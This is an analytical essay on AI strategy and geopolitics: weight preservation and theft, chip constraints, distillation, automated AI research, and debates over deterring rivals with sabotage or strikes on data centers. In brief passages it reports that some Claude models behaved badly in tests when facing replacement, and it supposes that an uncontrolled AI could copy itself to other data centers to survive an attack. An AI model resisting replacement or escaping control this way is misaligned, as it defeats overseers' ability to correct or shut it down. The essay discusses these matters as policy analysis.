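In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, a public example of a backup policy, Anthropic says it will keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every model its staff use significantly, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons are that some users prefer older models, researchers want to study them, and some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. It also takes seriously the possibility that models have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

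Anthropic writes that preserving weights avoids "irreversibly closing any doors". The policy also means that an attacker could not erase a released Claude model by destroying the data centers that run it. But the commitment doesn't cover checkpoints of a model still in training, and it doesn't specify how many copies Anthropic keeps or how far apart they are. The distance matters, as it did for AWS customers who kept data only in Bahrain.

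A rival that has a copy of a model may have less reason to attack the project that trained it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that doing so could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. They give this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. If the gap stays small, the fear of domination that is supposed to drive MAIM never becomes strong enough to justify an attack.

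Theft narrows the gap in power between states, as sabotage does, and a commenter who defends MAIM argued under the article that this makes it "arguably a type of maiming attack". But theft leaves more working copies of a powerful model in the world, whereas sabotage leaves fewer. A government that worries about losing control of AI altogether, as well as about losing to a rival, would be worse off after a theft.

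How well developers should protect their weights therefore depends on which danger seems greater. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of security as an option for people who prefer mutual deterrence to an American race for superintelligence, since rivals could then see more of each other's projects and sabotage them without physical strikes. Anthropic, by contrast, cited better protection of its weights as one reason for postponing its next training run. A developer that loses a copy to a foreign government can't regain exclusive control, because even if the government agreed to delete the file, nobody could confirm that it had kept no duplicate. But the leading companies release new models every few weeks, so a single copy would keep a rival level with them for only a short time unless the rival could improve the model itself.

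Publication spreads a model's weights furthest, and K3 shows how quickly a developer loses control of them. Willison noted that on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Less than three weeks later, on 14 August, Nvidia published its own version in a number format designed for its chips (NVIDIA, 2026). K3's license requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot can probably enforce that against a large business, but it has no way to recall the file from everyone else.

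A developer can also announce the date of publication in advance. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in late October, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that it had done so. Outsiders had more than a week's notice of an irreversible step, and a more exact date than Israel had for either reactor. But a government afraid that Moonshot would monopolize a powerful model had no reason to act before the deadline, since it could get the same model for free by waiting. The deadline would matter to a government with a different fear, such as criminals or terrorists getting a capable model and training away its safeguards, because publication would make their access permanent.

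China's state news agency, Xinhua, presents open weights as an alternative to a closed Western approach that it says lets a few companies and countries monopolize AI's benefits and risks. It reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models worldwide, but that figure may include many repeated downloads and small models, so it is a poor measure of how many people have a copy of K3.

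Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's monopoly on that model only. Moonshot or anyone else could keep a stronger one private. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index when Moonshot released it, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua. By November, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents by how well they do in real users' sessions, but it was only 13th overall, according to 问舟. Publishing a model that is somewhat behind the best does little to reassure a government worried about the best one.

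### Weights without chips

Anyone who gets the weights of a leading model still needs chips to run it, and a few chips can run it only for a few people. As a counterpoint to the argument about theft, Delaney raises the possibility that China's disadvantage in computing power might stop it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

Developers' behavior supports the objection. Anthropic calls preserving weights a low-cost step, yet it retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. DeepSeek had all of V4's weights but too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to use the model. When it launched V4 earlier in 2026, it warned that throughput, the amount of work it could handle at once, would be a problem until the second half of the year, when new Huawei chips were due,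 the South China Morning Post reported.

Chinese chips have enough memory to hold a frontier model. The Ascend 950PR, one of the two versions of Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has 128 GB, according to Epoch AI, so 16 of them could hold the 2-trillion-weight model. The chip shortage limits how much work the model can do. With identical weights at both sites, Colossus 2 could do about 14 times as much work as Horinger, by Epoch AI's central estimates. This difference in computing capacity also matters when a Chinese company publishes its weights. American cloud companies can run far more copies of K3 than Moonshot can, so publication may help the country with the most chips more than the country that trained the model.

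The chip shortage is easing. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of its newer models. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run the model on this hardware. Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that for years most such software was designed around Nvidia's chips, and adapting models to Huawei's took substantial time. The published code shortens that work for anyone who has the weights and Huawei hardware.

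The speeds are less impressive given that the system had already processed most of the text in each request and could reuse it. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) gives the reuse rate as 97.2%, which leaves about 2,750 tokens of new text in an average request. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID research institute, told the newspaper that DeepSeek had not published all the components a full online service needs, such as the system that stores reusable text across many machines. The phrase "substantial traffic" also does not specify what share of DeepSeek's users the Huawei chips serve. The statement is good evidence that a Chinese company can run a current model commercially on Chinese chips, but little can be inferred from it about how many copies the company could run.

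Zhong also says that if Chinese companies can move everyday inference to Chinese chips, they can use some of their scarcer high-end chips to develop the next frontier models, a point that matters more for the balance between countries. At least some training is also moving to Chinese hardware. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-weight model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). But the South China Morning Post's report on V4 described the most advanced Chinese models as reliant on American chips for training.

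Because a model needs chips to run, an attack on a cluster could still limit its use after the weights are safe. Suppose a developer runs copies of a finished model on 100,000 chips, using 16 for each copy, and an attack destroys all but 1,000 of the chips. The number of copies the developer can run falls from 6,250 to 62. The model still exists and is as capable as before, but the developer loses 99% of the work it could do until the chips are replaced, which takes a year in the earlier examples.

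Whether the first backup counts as a point of no return therefore depends on what the attacker fears. If the danger is that a single copy could do something terrible, such as help a small group make a biological weapon, then 16 surviving chips are enough, and destroying the rest of the cluster achieves very little. If the danger is an economy or an army with millions of AI workers, the chips matter more than the file, and attacking them could still cause a long delay. The debate over MAIM is mostly about a rival's sudden lead in power, which is closer to the second case.

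### What would survive without the weights

If an attack destroyed every copy of the weights, the researchers would still have their knowledge, as Iraq's did after the attack on Osirak, and that can save a lot of training. According to Xinhua, Moonshot says that new designs and training methods increased its computing efficiency by 250%. Taken literally, that is 3.5 times as much from each unit of computing power, so a training run that takes 60 days with those methods would take 210 without them. A team that lost its weights but remembered the methods could repeat the run in 60 days once it had chips again.

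Moonshot has made much of that knowledge public. It published a detailed technical report with K3, along with three pieces of its training software (MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv), according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Other developers can now use the report and software whatever happens to Moonshot. Published methods are probably a poor substitute for the team, though, since technical reports tend to leave out the failed experiments and small fixes that experienced staff remember.

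A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, without needing the stronger model's weights. Companies commonly distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. Distillation becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

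On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, which made their development significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used outputs from American models to train V3 and R1. If that is right, DeepSeek's published chip-hours leave out the part of the work behind those models that American companies had done.

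China criticized the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but object to the industrial scale of the Chinese firms' distillation and to their violations of American developers' terms of use. Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation matters across China's AI industry.

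Even 100 billion tokens of distilled text, a generous reading of "billions", would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, so distilled text is unlikely to replace pretraining. It could still matter a great deal in post-training, where good examples of reasoning are valuable in much smaller amounts. It is also easy to store. At about four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens take up 400 GB, a fifth of the size of the 2-trillion-weight file. A developer that lost its cluster and its weights could use a backup of that text to train its next model.

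Collecting more outputs from American models would be less reliable. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation also requires the stronger model to be running. If the agencies are right about how much Chinese companies learn from American models, a Chinese attack on the clusters that serve those models would cut off one of China's sources of progress.

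## Handing AI research to AI systems

A developer with a strong model and plenty of chips can set copies of the model to work on building its successor. One of the best-known proposed red lines in AI concerns this step. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of what states should deter by threatening sabotage. In a social media post that MIRI quotes, he argued that this is the most credible path to superintelligence, that it would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. If he is right, states would have both a reason to act before this step and a way to see it coming, which they lack for the other possible points of no return.

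### How research could speed itself up

Hendrycks and colleagues call handing AI research to AI systems an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people. They imagine an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a human, with 10,000 copies running at once. They don't assume this would make progress a million times faster, but they point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

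The speedup could then grow. The copies find better training methods, or ways to run the same model on fewer chips. The developer uses these to train a better model or run more copies, and the improved fleet starts the next round of research. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each round is harder than the last. Progress accelerates only if the fleet improves faster than the problems get harder.

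Suppose the fleet's first doubling of research ability takes six months. The table shows what happens if each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the same time, or 20% more.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 6 months | 4.8 months | 2.5 months | 20 months |
| The same | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
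| 20% longer | 6 months | 7.2 months | 12.4 months | 45 months |

In the first case, the doubling times add up to less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, however many doublings follow, though some physical limit would stop the process before then. Someone who had seen only the first doubling could not tell which case they were in.

### Why the window might close

A developer can hand AI research to AI systems without changing its computing cluster. The chips would take just as long to replace as before, but the number the developer needs could fall quickly.

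Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips at its main site and 5,000 somewhere else, with copies of its weights and code at both. As in earlier examples, a year of ordinary research halves the computing needed for a given result. If research runs at ten times the normal speed, the computing needed halves about every five weeks. After six months the methods are 2⁵ = 32 times as efficient, and the 5,000 spare chips can do what 160,000 could have done at the start. An attack that destroyed the main site on the first day would leave the developer with about a twentieth of its original research capacity, while the same attack six months later would leave it with about one and a half times that original capacity.

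The window for an attack closes in this example because destroying the building no longer undoes what the project has achieved. Iraq kept its scientists' knowledge after the attack on Osirak, but it could not copy the scientists the way an AI project can copy its AI systems. The example favors rapid self-improvement, since it assumes the full speedup from the first day and ignores any shortage of chips for experiments. Even so, an attack becomes less useful gradually rather than on a single day, though much faster than it did as Iran added centrifuges.

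Attacking could also become more dangerous. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers in September 2025, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. A rival that waited for proof of this might no longer dare to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that the developer could lose control, which it describes as the likely result of a recursion at full speed. If an AI system had already copied itself to other data centers, it would survive an attack that bombed only the original one.

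### Objections to the red line

MIRI objects that this line comes about as late as a line could. Some people think AI systems could go through a full cycle of recursive self-improvement before any outsider identified it and responded. Permitted uses are also close to forbidden ones. A fleet of AI systems that writes software on its own is acceptable, but the same fleet might soon produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. MIRI also objects that the help researchers get from AI increases smoothly, so on any given day a rival would struggle to justify saying that a developer had crossed the line.

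These objections are compatible, since a process can build up gradually for years and then finish quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first by saying that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. That may overestimate how quickly governments act. Israel's security cabinet was following the construction at al-Kibar by early June 2007, but Israel didn't attack until three months later. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections that MAIM calls for would still help states enforce earlier lines.

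Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Delaney that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. They cite American generals, who have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. But they accept that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger. "Fully automated AI research" is clearer, but a developer could keep one employee to approve each new training run and say that the research was not fully automated. A rival would then have to judge whether that employee understood what the AI systems were doing.

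The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could detect AI systems improving AI at all. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that things governments can count, such as chips and data centers, are poor guides to progress that depends on algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers even though they were watching China's AI industry closely. Arnold also expects progress to be spread over many laboratories and to come in bursts too fast for espionage and inspections to keep up. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or it could mistake the purchase of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

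A rough calculation supports Arnold. If each of the 10,000 copies needed 16 chips to itself, together they would occupy 160,000 chips, about 14% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The number could be far smaller, because one set of chips can serve many copies at once. Either way, the copies would fit into a data center that is already running, so satellite photos would show the same cooling fans as before.

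Finding out what the chips are doing requires a source inside the company. Arnold also argues that a spy who can tell whether AI systems are running the research can probably steal the results, so the developer's government has reason to treat monitoring as theft. If each side fears that the other is close and can't check, both have an incentive to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they attribute the problem to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They think rivals would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed a framework for it. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM, but it doesn't show that a recursion would be discernible, and a step that nobody can see is a poor deadline under any framework.

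### How much of the research AI does now

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports MIRI's view that automation is gradual, although it has been fast. Amodei's November essay describes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models, as "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

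According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

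The companies' figures depend heavily on what they count. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, which would be three-quarters of all days worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In November OpenAI reported that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, 2026, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*). Researchers choose what to delegate, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of the company's work.

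Anthropic, using a measure that sounds stricter, says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If states had set a limit at AI doing half of the research, OpenAI would have been well over it in September by its count of working days, while Anthropic would have been about halfway to it by its own measure. Because the measures differ, this doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had automated more.

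Independent assessors with unusual access also have trouble interpreting the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. A foreign government would be trying to reach a firmer conclusion with much less evidence.

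### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Researchers call this skill taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding on eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining or defending a model against hostile prompts.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The researcher then designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same limits with the same coding agent. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The benchmark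 compares each model with the best human attempt on each task:

*compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing the model needs to reach it*

If an expert's best result takes 40 hours and a model matches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. A run by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

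The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. It would grow about 1.8-fold in a year at the older rate and 16-fold at the newer one. A statistical test places the change at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. This is the closest thing to a sharp turn in the evidence, and Jaffe and Sherburn published it ten months later. But when they compared the quality of the final results without accounting for how much computing each model had used, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

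Because the coding agent is fixed, the 2.3 multiplier doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 could do the whole job by itself, including writing and debugging the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this with an older model, Opus 4.8, by having it do both parts of the work. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided, so the division probably doesn't distort the results much. They did not repeat the check with Opus 5.5.

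The clean scoring matters more, because researchers in the standard tasks can see how well each attempt does on a validation set, whereas researchers at a frontier company often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the version with hidden scoring. Frontier companies also run many experiments in parallel on far more than one chip.

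None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent much.

TasteVal also assigns every researcher a problem, and models seem weaker at choosing one. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test may understate their ability, because a good idea that no human pursued would count against them. Experienced researchers don't fully agree on which ideas are good. On an Anthropic test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, human researchers would match the test's preferred choices an estimated 77%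 of the time.

Gradual automation could still lead to an abrupt change. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an economic model of when AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, this condition holds for most plausible values of the model's main uncertain quantity. If a third of the money still goes to people, it holds only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending. These results are extrapolated from eight small tasks, but they suggest that the last part of automation could matter much more than the first. A rival would need to know how a company divides its research budget between people, AI systems and experiments to see that threshold coming.

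### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Some developers now also want limits on the use of AI to improve AI. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period.

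As an experiment, Anthropic is adopting a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In a highly critical response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that six generations of models would give 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay, on the deliberately generous assumption that nothing progresses during each wait.

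Anthropic's research continues with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would raise the speed of research from 1.7 to 1.8 times the unassisted rate, as in the earlier example, a two-week wait delays research by 14 × 0.1 ÷ 1.8 = about 0.8 days. The delay grows as models contribute more. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With a 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

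The wait sets a particular day on which a new Anthropic model may start work on its successors, which is unusual in this area. But an attack on day 13 would achieve almost the same thing as an attack on day 15, because the new model is only somewhat better than the one already doing the work. The start of the wait is also less definite than it seems, since developers often continue to train a model after they have a usable version.

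Outsiders would learn the date only if someone told them, because the chips would be busy with other work throughout the two weeks. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, who could in principle confirm that the company waited the full two weeks. A rival government would have the same trouble trusting these evaluators, or an agency's records under the proposed law, as it would have trusting the auditor that annawang proposes.

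## Choosing a moment to act: exercises, proposals and their critics

A government that feared a rival's AI project and saw no obvious deadline would have to decide how long it could wait. RAND has rehearsed this kind of decision with policymakers, researchers and people from the industry. In each exercise, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants have two hours to work through a crisis and recommend a response to the president. Girven, writing for RAND, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per run.

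### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with reports from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

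The participants had to judge whether either claim was technically plausible. The Chinese budget is more than five times what Epoch AI estimates had been spent on Colossus 2 by June 2026, so money would not be the obvious obstacle. The schedule is harder to believe, because even Colossus 2 took 16 months to reach nearly a gigawatt. A 12-month program would probably have to rely on existing or nearly finished data centers.

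Much of the participants' advice was about speeding up American AI. They often favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

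Their recommendations also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. If AGI means immediate and lasting dominance for its first owner, the government has almost no time left once a company announces it, but if it means a very capable digital worker, the government may have years. The participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

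Six short discussions of an invented crisis are weak evidence about what a real president would do, and Girven describes their aim as preparation rather than prediction. But they suggest that people given the same intelligence can disagree widely about when the deadline is. Israel's ministers, by contrast, agreed on what it meant for the reactor to start, though they argued about the consequences of bombing it once it was running.

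### The escalation ladder in MAIM

MAIM is meant to settle some of this before a crisis by making rivals expect sabotage if they try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary by the framework's authors, recommends "clearly communicated escalation ladders", series of responses that become more severe if the milder ones fail. The ladder begins with covert operations that degrade training runs and leads up to physical attacks on data centers, which, according to the summary, "some leaders may contemplate" if other measures falter.

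A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* praised the authors for discussing this openly, but complained that they kept describing what they wanted to happen as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Delaney separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other from the view that they should.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. First, China comes to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70% likely). China then sabotages American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (60%, if the first step holds). Finally, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%, if both earlier steps hold). The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one analyst's rough judgments, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely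 even when each step toward it is fairly likely.

The six-month requirement in the second step is hard to meet because developers can go back to a checkpoint, so sabotage that leaves their chips intact usually delays them by weeks. China would have to succeed at this repeatedly or do something much more destructive, and Delaney expects more severe measures to be less likely. The actions China would be most willing to take are therefore the least likely to cause a six-month delay.

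### What Jacob Stokes recommended, and what the headlines said

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a proposal for the United States to work out its timing in advance. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, makes no prediction about whether or when AGI will arrive. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices facing the two governments in four phases:

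1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both countries have it.

If these phases were distinct, the end of the second would be the natural deadline for a preventive strike. Stokes warns that they might blur together, because AGI's emergence could be "neither discrete nor observable". He also argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. If so, a rival could still have time to respond in the third phase.

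One of his nine recommendations is to rehearse the decision in an exercise that explores when and how Washington might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. Participants could decide that there is no good moment to intervene. His other recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

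Stokes does discuss military strikes elsewhere in the report. According to a commentary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), the options he considers range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has achieved AGI. Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

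At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This request for planning is more concrete than the recommendation to hold an exercise. To do this assessment, the agencies would have to decide what evidence of Chinese progress would be enough to risk a war.

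The press coverage soon lost these distinctions. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that the report starts from the assumption that AGI is inevitable, a claim Stokes had avoided making. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned an option Stokes had discussed into an instruction. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described strikes as the report's recommendation. The headlines had some basis, since Stokes wants the government to consider strikes seriously, but he does not recommend them.

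### Reactions in Washington and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He thought it extremely reckless to attack them for what China might or might not do with them later. This objection applies to any preventive strike but is especially strong here, because a data center that could train a dangerous model will usually be used for ordinary work.

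*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, put "reckless in the extreme" in its headline. The 华侨网 commentary acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that publishing such ideas poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason for war. *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese video report featuring the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao, attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

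Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, gave the most detailed answer. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports that Hu wrote that China should treat an American attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, and said he aimed to deter an attack rather than start a war.

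Hu is a commentator, so this is not Chinese policy. But his red line is much clearer than any that Stokes's agencies could draw, because everyone would know when a missile had hit a data center, while the attacker would have to act on an uncertain estimate of China's progress. 愛傳媒 also pointed out the awkward timing of this argument, which went on as the two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September.

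### The case against choosing a trigger at all

Some analysts think there is no single moment for Stokes's exercise to identify. FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting attended by two members of Congress and experts from several research institutions. It concludes that the dangers of advanced AI grow as AI systems become more capable, and do not depend on a single technological milestone.

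Mazarr argues that without an obvious threshold, intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If both sides still committed to attacking at the critical moment, he writes, each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which a misunderstanding would be as dangerous as a real breakthrough.

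He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is very centralized and relatively easy to damage. These views are compatible, because destroying a site like Colossus 2 could set one company back by months without stopping the country's other developers. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so the threat would be least useful against the fastest project.

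Mueller argues, in Kreps and colleagues, that beliefs matter more than facts, which makes the choice of moment even harder to predict. Leaders who expected a decisive and permanent defeat might gamble on a war they would probably lose, as Japan's did in 1941, even if AGI would never have brought that defeat. War would be less likely if China's leaders believed they could let the United States reach AGI first, learn what they could through espionage, and put the technology to better use. They would then have no deadline for acting, and an attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects a moment of profound disadvantage.

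Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in all of them. They find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. This would reverse the situation at Osirak, where Israel had to act before its enemy's reactor started. A state with an AGI monopoly would already have AGI and would have to act before a second country caught up. It would know a great deal about its own project but would still have to guess how close the other country was.

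James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason why even a monopoly on AGI might not be worth a war. He argues that AGI would not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation, because no state could test a disarming first strike under real conditions and the target would have many ways to protect some of its weapons. If leaders on both sides believed this, they would be less afraid of losing the race.

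### Deterrence without a clear line

Defenders of deterrence reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger, as Delaney argues with the example of Russian jets and NATO. Mueller, who is discussing deterrence in general rather than defending MAIM, partly supports this. A specific red line can make a threat more credible, but it also lets an opponent see how close it can safely come, when a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. He adds that leaders like to keep their options open, and that in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out specific threats.

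This departs from MAIM less than it may seem to. A state could make clear what it was prepared to do but leave uncertain when it would act. But a developer makes many decisions a month about what to train and how many chips to use, and any of them might be the one that a rival can't accept. Some uncertainty may make the developer cautious, but if there is too much, it can't tell which decisions would keep it safe and so has less reason to hold back.

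Delaney's other reply is that gradual escalation can reveal a line, since the first response would probably be minor sabotage. This works only if the victim knows who was responsible and why. Mueller points out that a state may choose a small attack precisely because it expects to avoid blame. A training run that fails for no apparent reason looks like a software error, so the developer doesn't learn what to stop doing. If the attacker admits responsibility, the message is clearer but the risk of retaliation is higher.

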